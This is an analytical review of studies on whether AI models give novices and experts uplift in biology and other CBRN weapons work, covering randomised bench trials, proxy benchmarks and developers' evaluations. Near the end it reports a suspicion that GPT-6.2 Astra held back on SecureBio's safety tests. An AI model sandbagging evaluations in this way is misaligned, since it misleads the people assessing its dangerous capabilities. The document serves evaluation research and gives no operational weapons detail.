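Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had some scientific or technical background and could program. Most did a single long coding or design task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

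Models raised the novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold (17 ÷ 5), from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large gain. The paper describes assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, novices with AI models scored 28%, while novices with only the internet scored 5%. The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores don't show what they could do with more time.

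Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and assisted novices 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so part of the gap probably came from novices rejecting good answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, so this is weak evidence that novices improved on the models' answers.

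Novices gained nothing from models on a long virology design exercise, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the main published paper on the subject, which may have removed the need for much of the help that models usually provide. If so, much of the gain elsewhere came from finding the right source. This result is less reliable than the others because the version people received was missing part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

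This study was only partly a randomised controlled trial, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, counts it as one. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than at random. A few unusually able or careless people among those ten could also have shifted the results for six of the eight tests.

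Written protocols are closer to laboratory work than quiz questions are. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making microbes from genetic material. A novice might still be unable to follow such a protocol. The institute has also studied hands-on work, but the team behind the large bench trial lists that research among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

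### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

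Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

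Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The other percentages in the table follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
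| Cloning DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The evidence is strongest for growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant (P = 0.025), but the team tested only for a benefit from models and did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent tests and no real effects, at least one would look significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

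Even without models, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a related argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience for security.

### Nine completions

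The main result does not rule out that models help. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have outperformed the other (6 of 77 against 5 of 76).

The uncertainty depends mostly on how many people finished, not on how many took part. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of a ratio like this one, and its standard error is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

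The 4 and the 5 are the numbers of people who finished, and the two fractions based on them account for nearly all of the error. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, which gives 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. Even a trial ten times as large, with the same completion rates, would give an interval from about 0.53 to 1.18.

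The team had planned for far more completions, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the model group (about 31) would finish. Biologists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

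Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and uses each task's results to improve the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that novices with AI models succeed 1.42 times as often as those without, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. If 20% of novices could complete a task unaided, the estimate implies that 28% could do so with an AI model, with an interval of 15% to 52%. The data therefore fit a modest gain best, but are also compatible with a large gain, no gain or a lower success rate.

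The combined estimate is post hoc, meaning the team chose the analysis after seeing the results. Researchers who can choose among many analyses may settle on one that finds an effect, even without intending to. The team compared several versions of the model and got similar estimates, which makes the figure more credible but doesn't narrow the interval.

Gains on successive steps multiply, so a 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely. But the team's statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks, probably in part because people with AI models did no better at cloning.

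Models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the comparison group completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent. A better analysis of how far each person got puts the probability that models helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped novices start tasks and get further into them. For a weapons project, this would matter mainly if people who get further eventually finish, which an eight-week trial could not establish.

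### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The two studies of novices used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why novices gained so much at a computer and so little in the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Part of the gap must come from the work itself, the people or the way they used the models.

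The participants' chat transcripts suggest that the models were often wrong, so the novices' lack of practical skill may not be the full explanation. Cloning requires choosing suitable pieces of DNA and the materials to join them, and models frequently recommended the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but were no quicker to request the correct materials. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

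Scientists at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reanalysed the transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) conclude that models frequently gave incorrect advice and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that advice has become more accurate since mid-2025. In one example, a 2026 model recommends the right pieces of DNA and the right method, both of which an older model got wrong.

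This matters for predicting how much newer models will help. A better model can correct bad advice fairly easily, but it may do much less for someone who lacks manual skill. The trial's results give a rough upper limit on the effect of fixing cloning alone. Of the 77 people with models, 14 succeeded at producing the virus, so even if all 77 had completed the cloning task, at most 14 (18.2%) could have finished the core sequence. That would be nearly three times the rate in the internet-only group, but more than four in five would still have failed. The real limit could be somewhat higher, because people who finished cloning sooner would have had more time for the other tasks.

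How people used the models may also have affected their results. Forty per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one, although several tasks depended on judging what cells or samples looked like. People who used models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This might mean that the models helped little, but people who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. During the trial, people with access to models became less convinced that models helped, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

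### Trained scientists and automated laboratories

Models have produced clearer gains when scientists do the laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio to improve a routine cloning procedure. GPT-5 proposed 44 variations of the step that joins pieces of DNA, in five rounds of eight to ten. Scientists tested them, counted the resulting bacterial colonies and gave the model the best results before the next round. They answered its clarifying questions but did not suggest ideas. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways to improve the next step, in which bacteria take up the DNA.

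The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA as the standard procedure. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which improved the second step 36-fold. Other researchers had already published a similar idea. The more original proposal added two proteins that help matching ends of DNA pair up and improved the joining step 2.6-fold. OpenAI calls the combined improvement "additive", but 79 is much closer to the product of the two gains (about 94) than to their sum (about 39).

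OpenAI and Red Queen Bio checked the result themselves. Their first screen tested each variation only once, which tends to select lucky results, and many of the best variations did less well when the scientists tested them again. The 79-fold figure comes from three later experiments on the winning combination, and sequencing confirmed the clones. The scientists also removed the added proteins to check that the proteins had caused the improvement in joining. These checks are sensible, but OpenAI does not report a replication by an outside laboratory. It also says the gains are specific to this set-up and it doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most uses.

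The project doesn't measure uplift, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5. An experienced biologist who could test 57 variations might have found the handling change too. Getting more clones from a procedure that already works is also different from getting it to work at all, and a 79-fold improvement would not help a novice who gets no clones.

A robot then ran both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early variations. In the robot's runs, the variation showed a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard procedure, close to the 2.39-fold improvement that human scientists measured, even though the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as they did.

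Automated laboratories allow much larger searches. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5, working with Ginkgo Bioworks, ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. This was a gain in efficiency at a company that already had the robots and the staff to run them.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lets AI agents run more of the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) summarises the *Nature* paper about it. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and the agents plan it and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Humans still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the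 results. A user of such a system may need much less skill, but only because skilled people have built it and help run it. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the paper does not show that novices could do dangerous work, and does not estimate how much the system would help them.

### Why a suggestion is worth more to an expert

Experts can spot bad advice that novices miss, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts also ask more precise questions. The experiments with Red Queen Bio point to another advantage, which is that the scientists started with a working procedure, could compare every suggestion with it, and got results within a day or two. A laboratory that can test ten suggestions this way needs only one of them to be good. A novice who tries one suggestion and fails can't tell whether the cause was the advice, the materials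 or a mistake at the bench.

Unreliable models can therefore still be quite useful to a well-run laboratory. They are much less useful to someone working alone who can make only a few attempts, which is how many people imagine a malicious novice.

The evidence that experts gain more is still indirect. Companies choose which demonstrations to run and publish, and a project in which a model's suggestions failed would attract little attention. The novice trial had a control group and a main outcome that the team fixed in advance. Some of the apparent difference between experts and novices may therefore come from comparing company demonstrations with a controlled trial. Experts don't always succeed with models, as Anthropic's tests with virology protocols showed. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether models help experienced laboratory scientists most or people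 skilled at using AI.

A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning trained biologists to use either a model or only the internet, then asking both groups to get the same unfamiliar but harmless procedure working on the same budget. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now, because expert trials will be much harder to run than the novice trial. It also recommends a new bench trial roughly every six months, and says that a shortage of people who can run these trials is a bigger obstacle than cost.

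It's also unclear whether the novice trial overstates or understates what models would add outside a study. Participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials, set up equipment or link the tasks into one project, so they avoided several problems that a model might not have been able to solve. But they could work only during sessions, and a determined person could spend many more hours learning to use a model well.

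Nobody appears to have published a bench trial that gave novices a 2026 model. The newest large trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before the current models came out, and its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Its upper limit of 2.6 times per task therefore applies to the models of that summer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, even a large gain at the bench would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor.

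## Does skill in harmless science predict skill in weapons-relevant science?

The novices in the large bench trial worked only with harmless material, as did nearly all the models in the tests described earlier. Developers use harmless tasks as proxies because they can't ask anyone to build a weapon to test whether a model helps. But a high score on a proxy is evidence about weapons only if skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the dangerous one, and researchers have seldom checked whether it does.

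### What a proxy has to do

A harmless task is a valid proxy for a dangerous one only if it needs the same skills. Working out why a yeast culture died may take much the same reasoning as troubleshooting work with a dangerous organism. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that lab experience with one bacterium helps little with another, so the two tasks may share the reasoning but not the hands-on skills.

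A proxy also has to rank models in the same order as the dangerous task. If one model does better on the proxy but another is better at the dangerous task, a developer that trusts the proxy will put its strongest safeguards on the wrong model.

Finally, the proxy has to give warning before the dangerous ability appears. A test can measure the right skills and rank models perfectly but still give no warning in time. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives figures from April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, the harmless troubleshooting questions in LAB-Bench, while human experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, where the task is to find the mistake in a protocol, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. Yet o3 was already in the 95th percentile of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer that had waited for models to match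 experts on harmless protocols would have acted too late. The comparison is rough, because different experts took the tests under different conditions. A lower threshold would have worked, but nobody could have known how low to set it without the virology scores.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical check on proxies. Researchers would rate tasks on several dimensions and calculate how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would pass if it predicted performance on similar but distinct tasks, with an R² above, for example, 0.25 on new data. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that another set accounts for.

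An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% (1 − √0.75). If forecasts of a score on a hazardous task usually missed by 10 points without the proxy, they would still miss by 8.7 points with it. That may be enough to discard useless proxies, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model. The check also covers only tasks that resemble the proxy, so researchers would have to extrapolate to a dangerous task that may resemble it much less.

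Evaluators narrow this gap with restricted tests on hazardous subjects. Meta, for instance, sorts its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities and private tests of high-risk abilities. Even the high-risk tests are proxies, since passing a written test is not the same as making something. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory from start to finish.

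Vaccaro and colleagues want to close this last gap with an equation that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. Researchers could then save human trials for spot checks and for models with worrying forecasts. But each trial supplies very little data for the equation. The large bench trial gave its participants models from three companies at once, so it gives one uplift estimate for the whole group.

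### Published correlations

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest published evidence on whether general ability predicts hazardous ability. The researchers calculated an overall capability score for each of 26 chat models, with half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, from 12 tests of skills such as common sense, reading and mathematics. They then compared these scores with the models' scores on WMDP, whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues later used to test data filtering.

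| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with overall capability | Rank correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs because they count a low WMDP score as safe. The correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A model's overall ability predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as a student's math score on one exam predicts their score on the other.

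However, ranking the models by the amount of computation used in training worked just as well and gave nearly the right order (the team had figures for 21 of them). WMDP also mostly measures stored knowledge, and none of the 12 general tests involves research. The study therefore links general ability to knowledge of hazardous facts, but it does not show that skill in harmless research predicts skill in hazardous research.

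In studies of ordinary benchmarks, a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that a single component explains nearly 80% of the variation in ability among 77 open models. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

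*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to having the data needed to answer this question, because it tested models on both LAB-Bench and hazardous biology. But it compares each set of scores with how safely the models respond to dangerous requests. No published study appears to have tested whether models' scores on harmless research tasks predict their scores on restricted tests of hazardous science, after controlling for general capability.

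### Five invented models

Allowing for overall strength matters because AI models have improved at almost everything over time. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. For example, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any sensible test would rank the newer model higher.

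An example with five invented models shows how far this can mislead. The trend for scores in harmless science starts at 20 in 2022 and rises by 10 points a year. The trend for hazardous science starts at 10 and rises at the same rate. Each model scores slightly above or below the trend for its year.

| Model | Year | Harmless score | Difference from trend | Hazardous score | Difference from trend |
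|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 24 | +4 | 8 | −2 |
| B | 2023 | 28 | −2 | 24 | +4 |
| C | 2024 | 36 | −4 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 2025 | 48 | −2 | 36 | −4 |
| E | 2026 | 64 | +4 | 52 | +2 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.95. But the differences from trend are uncorrelated, because multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives −8 − 8 + 0 + 8 + 8 = 0. A developer that already knew a model's release date would learn nothing more about its hazardous score from its harmless one.

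A high score on harmless science can be a good sign of hazardous ability, even if the test doesn't measure that ability directly, as long as the two always rise together. But developers can break this link by changing how they train models. For example, a proxy based on general tests would have shown almost no difference between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, although the filtered ones knew much less hazardous biology. Such a proxy can also underestimate ability. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its index of overall capability despite being very capable in their own field, so a model built for biology could look weaker than it is.

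### A test that would settle it

Researchers could settle the question by scoring many models on three things: harmless research tasks, restricted hazardous ones, and a range of tests unrelated to either, to measure overall strength. The models should come from several developers and have similar release dates. The researchers would then fit the equation

hazardous score = a + b × overall strength + c × harmless research score + error

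If c is clearly above zero, harmless research skill predicts hazardous ability beyond what overall strength already predicts. If c is close to zero, the research test is just another measure of overall strength, and a cheaper general test would predict hazardous ability equally well. The researchers should also fit the equation on older models and see how well it predicts newer ones, since developers need predictions for models that don't exist yet.

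Suppose that overall strength has a correlation of 0.90 with harmless research scores and 0.87 with hazardous scores. Strength alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.78 between the two sets of scores (0.90 × 0.87). If the researchers observed 0.85, the correlation left after removing the effect of strength would be

(0.85 − 0.783) ÷ √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.87²)) = 0.31

Having an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small would require roughly 80 models. Few developers release leading models, so finding 80 would mean including much weaker or older ones, which brings back the problem of release dates. Models from the same developer also aren't fully independent. For example, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the main dimension from its data and nicknamed what was left after Anthropic's Claude models.

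A developer could avoid some of this with an experiment. It could train some copies of a model on harmless research problems and others on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare their scores on tests of weapons-relevant science under tight security. If the first group improved more, the difference would be due to the training and not to release dates. Li and colleagues used similar logic in their experiment with mathematics training on small models.

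Refusals complicate any of these designs. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, but Infobae reports that Rosalind correctly answered 78.3% of a set of questions on biological risk and Astra 63.3%. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while Rosalind refused 9.4%. A ranking by raw score would place them 15 points apart.

Evaluators can leave out refused questions, but that introduces another error. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests and scored highly on the rest. If a model would get 80% on the easier half of a test and 40% on the harder half, its true score is 60%, but it scores 80% if it refuses the harder half and those questions are left out. The most reliable comparison would use versions of the models without safeguards, which developers share with very few outsiders.

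### Virology scores and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio is one of those few outsiders, and its best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop the questions. Many combine text and images, and many came from obscure practical problems in the virologists' own experiments. The authors tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Experts averaged about 22%, although they were answering questions in their own specialities, which they had not written or reviewed.

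AI Frontiers calls the test a "reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". It also argues that high scores are unsurprising, because models had been approaching doctoral level in other sciences and virology is a science like any other. If this is right, progress in harmless science should bring similar progress in virology.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) allows a rough check. SecureBio tested several pre-release versions of the model and compared the results with those of earlier models. The table also includes OpenAI's own result on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can do scientific work at a computer's command line.

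| Test | What it covers | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a computer | Up 9 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | Up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Organisms that cause human disease | Up slightly |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Molecular biology | Down |
| World-Class Biology | Highly specialised biology | Down |

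GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the virology test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score. SecureBio concludes that the model remained highly capable but showed mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability.

The harmless score rose by more than the virology score, and two of the biology scores fell, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence against the idea that skill in harmless science predicts skill in weapons-relevant science. Three points on the virology test is about ten questions. Suppose the two models got different results on 64 questions, with the newer one right on 37 and the older one right on 27. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared the same underlying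 model, and their virology scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. Test settings also affect scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models compared with it had not.

The results also don't divide neatly between harmless and hazardous subjects. The score rose on the human-pathogen test, which Meta classes as high-risk, but fell on one of the two tests it classes as dual-use, virology and molecular biology. The format of the tests may explain more, since Terminal-Bench-Science requires a model to do a piece of work, whereas SecureBio's four knowledge tests require it to answer questions.

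SecureBio also has a practical test, ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads scientific papers about a biological AI tool and has to reproduce the tool by itself. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, and in some cases exceeded the published baseline. This fits its strong result on Terminal-Bench-Science. But SecureBio's summary doesn't give GPT-6 Astra's score, so it is unclear whether performance on the two tests rose together.

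An earlier release had more consistent results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the group had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests. Scores can rise together over several generations and still diverge from one model to the next. That is a serious limitation for a developer, which mostly needs to know whether its new model is more dangerous than the one it already sells.

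thezvi sees signs that GPT-6.2 Astra may have held back in its answers to SecureBio. If so, the usual order of trust is reversed, because a model has less reason to hold back on an ordinary science task than on one that looks like a safety test. Harmless proxies could then be the better measure of what the model can do. Researchers would also struggle to prove it, since holding back on the hazardous test would weaken the very correlation they were looking for.

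### Ideas for new threats

The two pandemic experts judged GPT-6.2 Astra weak at thinking up new threats, which raises the question of transfer more sharply. According to the system card passages Turner quotes, they used a version of the model without safeguards, and their short prompts imitated an adversary who had no specialised knowledge and was still looking for dangerous ideas to pursue. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta thresholds compared earlier specifically covers a novice looking for a novel threat.

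The same model was much better than virologists at troubleshooting and did well in Sequitur's simulation of laboratory work with harmless organisms. One explanation for the experts' disappointment with its ideas is that skill in harmless science doesn't transfer to weapons, which would undermine the use of harmless tests as proxies for weapons-relevant skill. Another is that the model's creativity is weak in every subject. That would support using such proxies, because a harmless test of creativity would have revealed the same weakness.

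Mythos 5.2's poor judgement of novelty in ordinary research is some evidence of general weakness, although it is a different company's model. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on its designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets, though specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates to test.

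These findings are compatible if inventing something to a specification is easier than deciding what to invent. In the protein work, researchers supplied the target and could also specify the protein's shape and where it should attach. The pandemic experts deliberately supplied very little. Their verdict is therefore weaker evidence about what the model could do for an expert who already has a direction in mind, and experts are the most likely to manage the later work.

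The published verdict also omits how many ideas the experts saw, and it includes no comparison with an earlier model or with what a person without specialised knowledge would have thought of. EUREKA-Bench grades novelty in harmless biology, but its scores can't provide that comparison because it requires a working program.

A matched test could help explain why the model did badly when asked for new ideas about threats. The same model would get equally short prompts asking for new ideas in a harmless field, such as how plants attract pollinators. Experts in that field would rate the ideas for novelty and plausibility without knowing which came from the model and which from scientists. If the model did as badly as it did with threats, its creativity would be the likely problem. If it did much better, either the skill had failed to transfer or the model had held back.

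A third set of prompts would help separate those two explanations. These would cover harmless subjects that sound alarming, such as why a medieval plague died out. A model that withheld ideas whenever a prompt mentioned disease would do badly on these too, while one that only lacked ideas for weapons would do about as well as it did on pollination.

The test would have to be much larger than the original exercise. If experts judged 20% of the harmless ideas to be new and plausible but only 5% of the threat ideas, OpenAI would need about 75 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could publish the ratings of the harmless ideas in full. It would have to keep the threat ideas secret, but could still release the two percentages.

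## Does one gain in research ability raise risk in every domain at once?

If every weapons-relevant science draws on research ability, a better model could cause correlated uplift, an increase in several risks at once. In a hypothetical case where four independent domains each have a 1% chance of a serious attack per year, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

| Effect of a new model | At least one attack in a year | At least one attack in ten years |
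|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 33% |
| Risk doubles in one domain | 4.9% | 40% |
| Risk doubles in all four domains | 7.8% | 55% |

If a separate team reviews each of the four domains, each team will report a rise of one percentage point, which it may reasonably call small. No one is responsible for tracking the total, which has risen by almost four points.

Adding up the reviews could fix that, whether or not the gains are correlated. Correlation matters because it makes a bad result in one domain a warning about the others. Suppose that before any testing, a new model has a 25% chance of doubling the risk in each domain. The expected chance of an attack in a year is about 4.9%, whether the risks double independently or always together. But once a test shows that the cyber risk has doubled, the best estimate of the total is 5.6% if the risks double independently and 7.8% if they always double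 together. A developer that believed the gains were correlated would tighten its biology safeguards after a bad cyber result, without waiting for a biology test.

### One method applied to four kinds of weapon

Most studies of uplift cover a single domain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Radiological weapons harm people with radiation but without a nuclear explosion. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested one unnamed model before its release.

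The 527 participants wrote attack plans that nobody carried out. In three of the domains, they had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. The nuclear group had no minimum coursework requirement. Some people planned for six hours with only the internet, and others planned with the model from the start. Some of the internet-only group returned for four more hours to revise their plans with the model.

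Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate, complete and likely to work. Operational experts, who had studied terrorism or organised crime or had worked in the military, intelligence or police, judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical steps without being caught. The team counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

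| Domain | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Level that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (smuggling only) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Radiological uplift was the most concerning and biological uplift the least. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science, but it improved the operational side of revised plans almost enough to meet the threshold. This result is hard to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work.

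The evidence for the radiological finding is also incomplete. Gupta and colleagues count it as material uplift, but their rule requires gains in both new and revised plans, and they describe significant gains only in the new ones. Technical graders gave the new plans an average 28% chance of delivery and the revised plans 17%. Amazon trained the model further and strengthened its filters before release, and the team reports that the model then fell below the thresholds.

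### Does each domain need its own test?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each domain independently, because general benchmarks cannot predict how a model will do in a particular domain. This is sound practical advice, since a developer that had tested only biology would have missed the radiological result.

As a claim about how abilities are related, it goes further than the evidence. Results from one model can't show whether scores in the four domains rise together as models improve. The next model might improve by the same amount in all four, which would be consistent with these results. Amazon could test this by running its next few models on the same scenarios with the same graders.

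The differences between domains may also be smaller than they look. Suppose that scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, and that the model adds 12 points to radiological plans and 6 to biological ones. With this study's group sizes, the radiological gain would be three standard errors from zero and the biological gain 1.7, so only the radiological gain would be statistically significant. Yet the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains would run from −4.5 to 16.5 points, which includes zero. The team would need to test that difference directly to show that uplift varies by domain, and it reports no such test.

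The baseline may also have differed between domains. Graders rated the instruction as expert-level in nearly the same share of chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological domain had material uplift, perhaps because the internet was a better substitute for the model in chemistry. If so, the same ability could produce uplift in some domains and not in others.

The levels of concern also differ because the team based them on how often known plots had succeeded. The chemical level is 55% and the radiological level is 7%. All four domains would have reached a shared level of 7%, but none would have reached one of 55%. These figures also describe how good the assisted plans were, not how much the model had improved them.

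The expert-level ratings, which ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, are the best evidence of real differences between domains. But each domain had one scenario and its own technical graders (the radiological and nuclear panels mostly overlapped), so the biology scenario may have been harder or its graders stricter.

### What developers measure, and the gap in nuclear testing

Amazon's broader assessment, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), reports that a planning exercise with nearly 800 participants also showed radiological uplift and put the model below the overall threshold. Nemesys Insights ran this exercise too, and it may be the same one that Gupta and colleagues analysed, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent findings.

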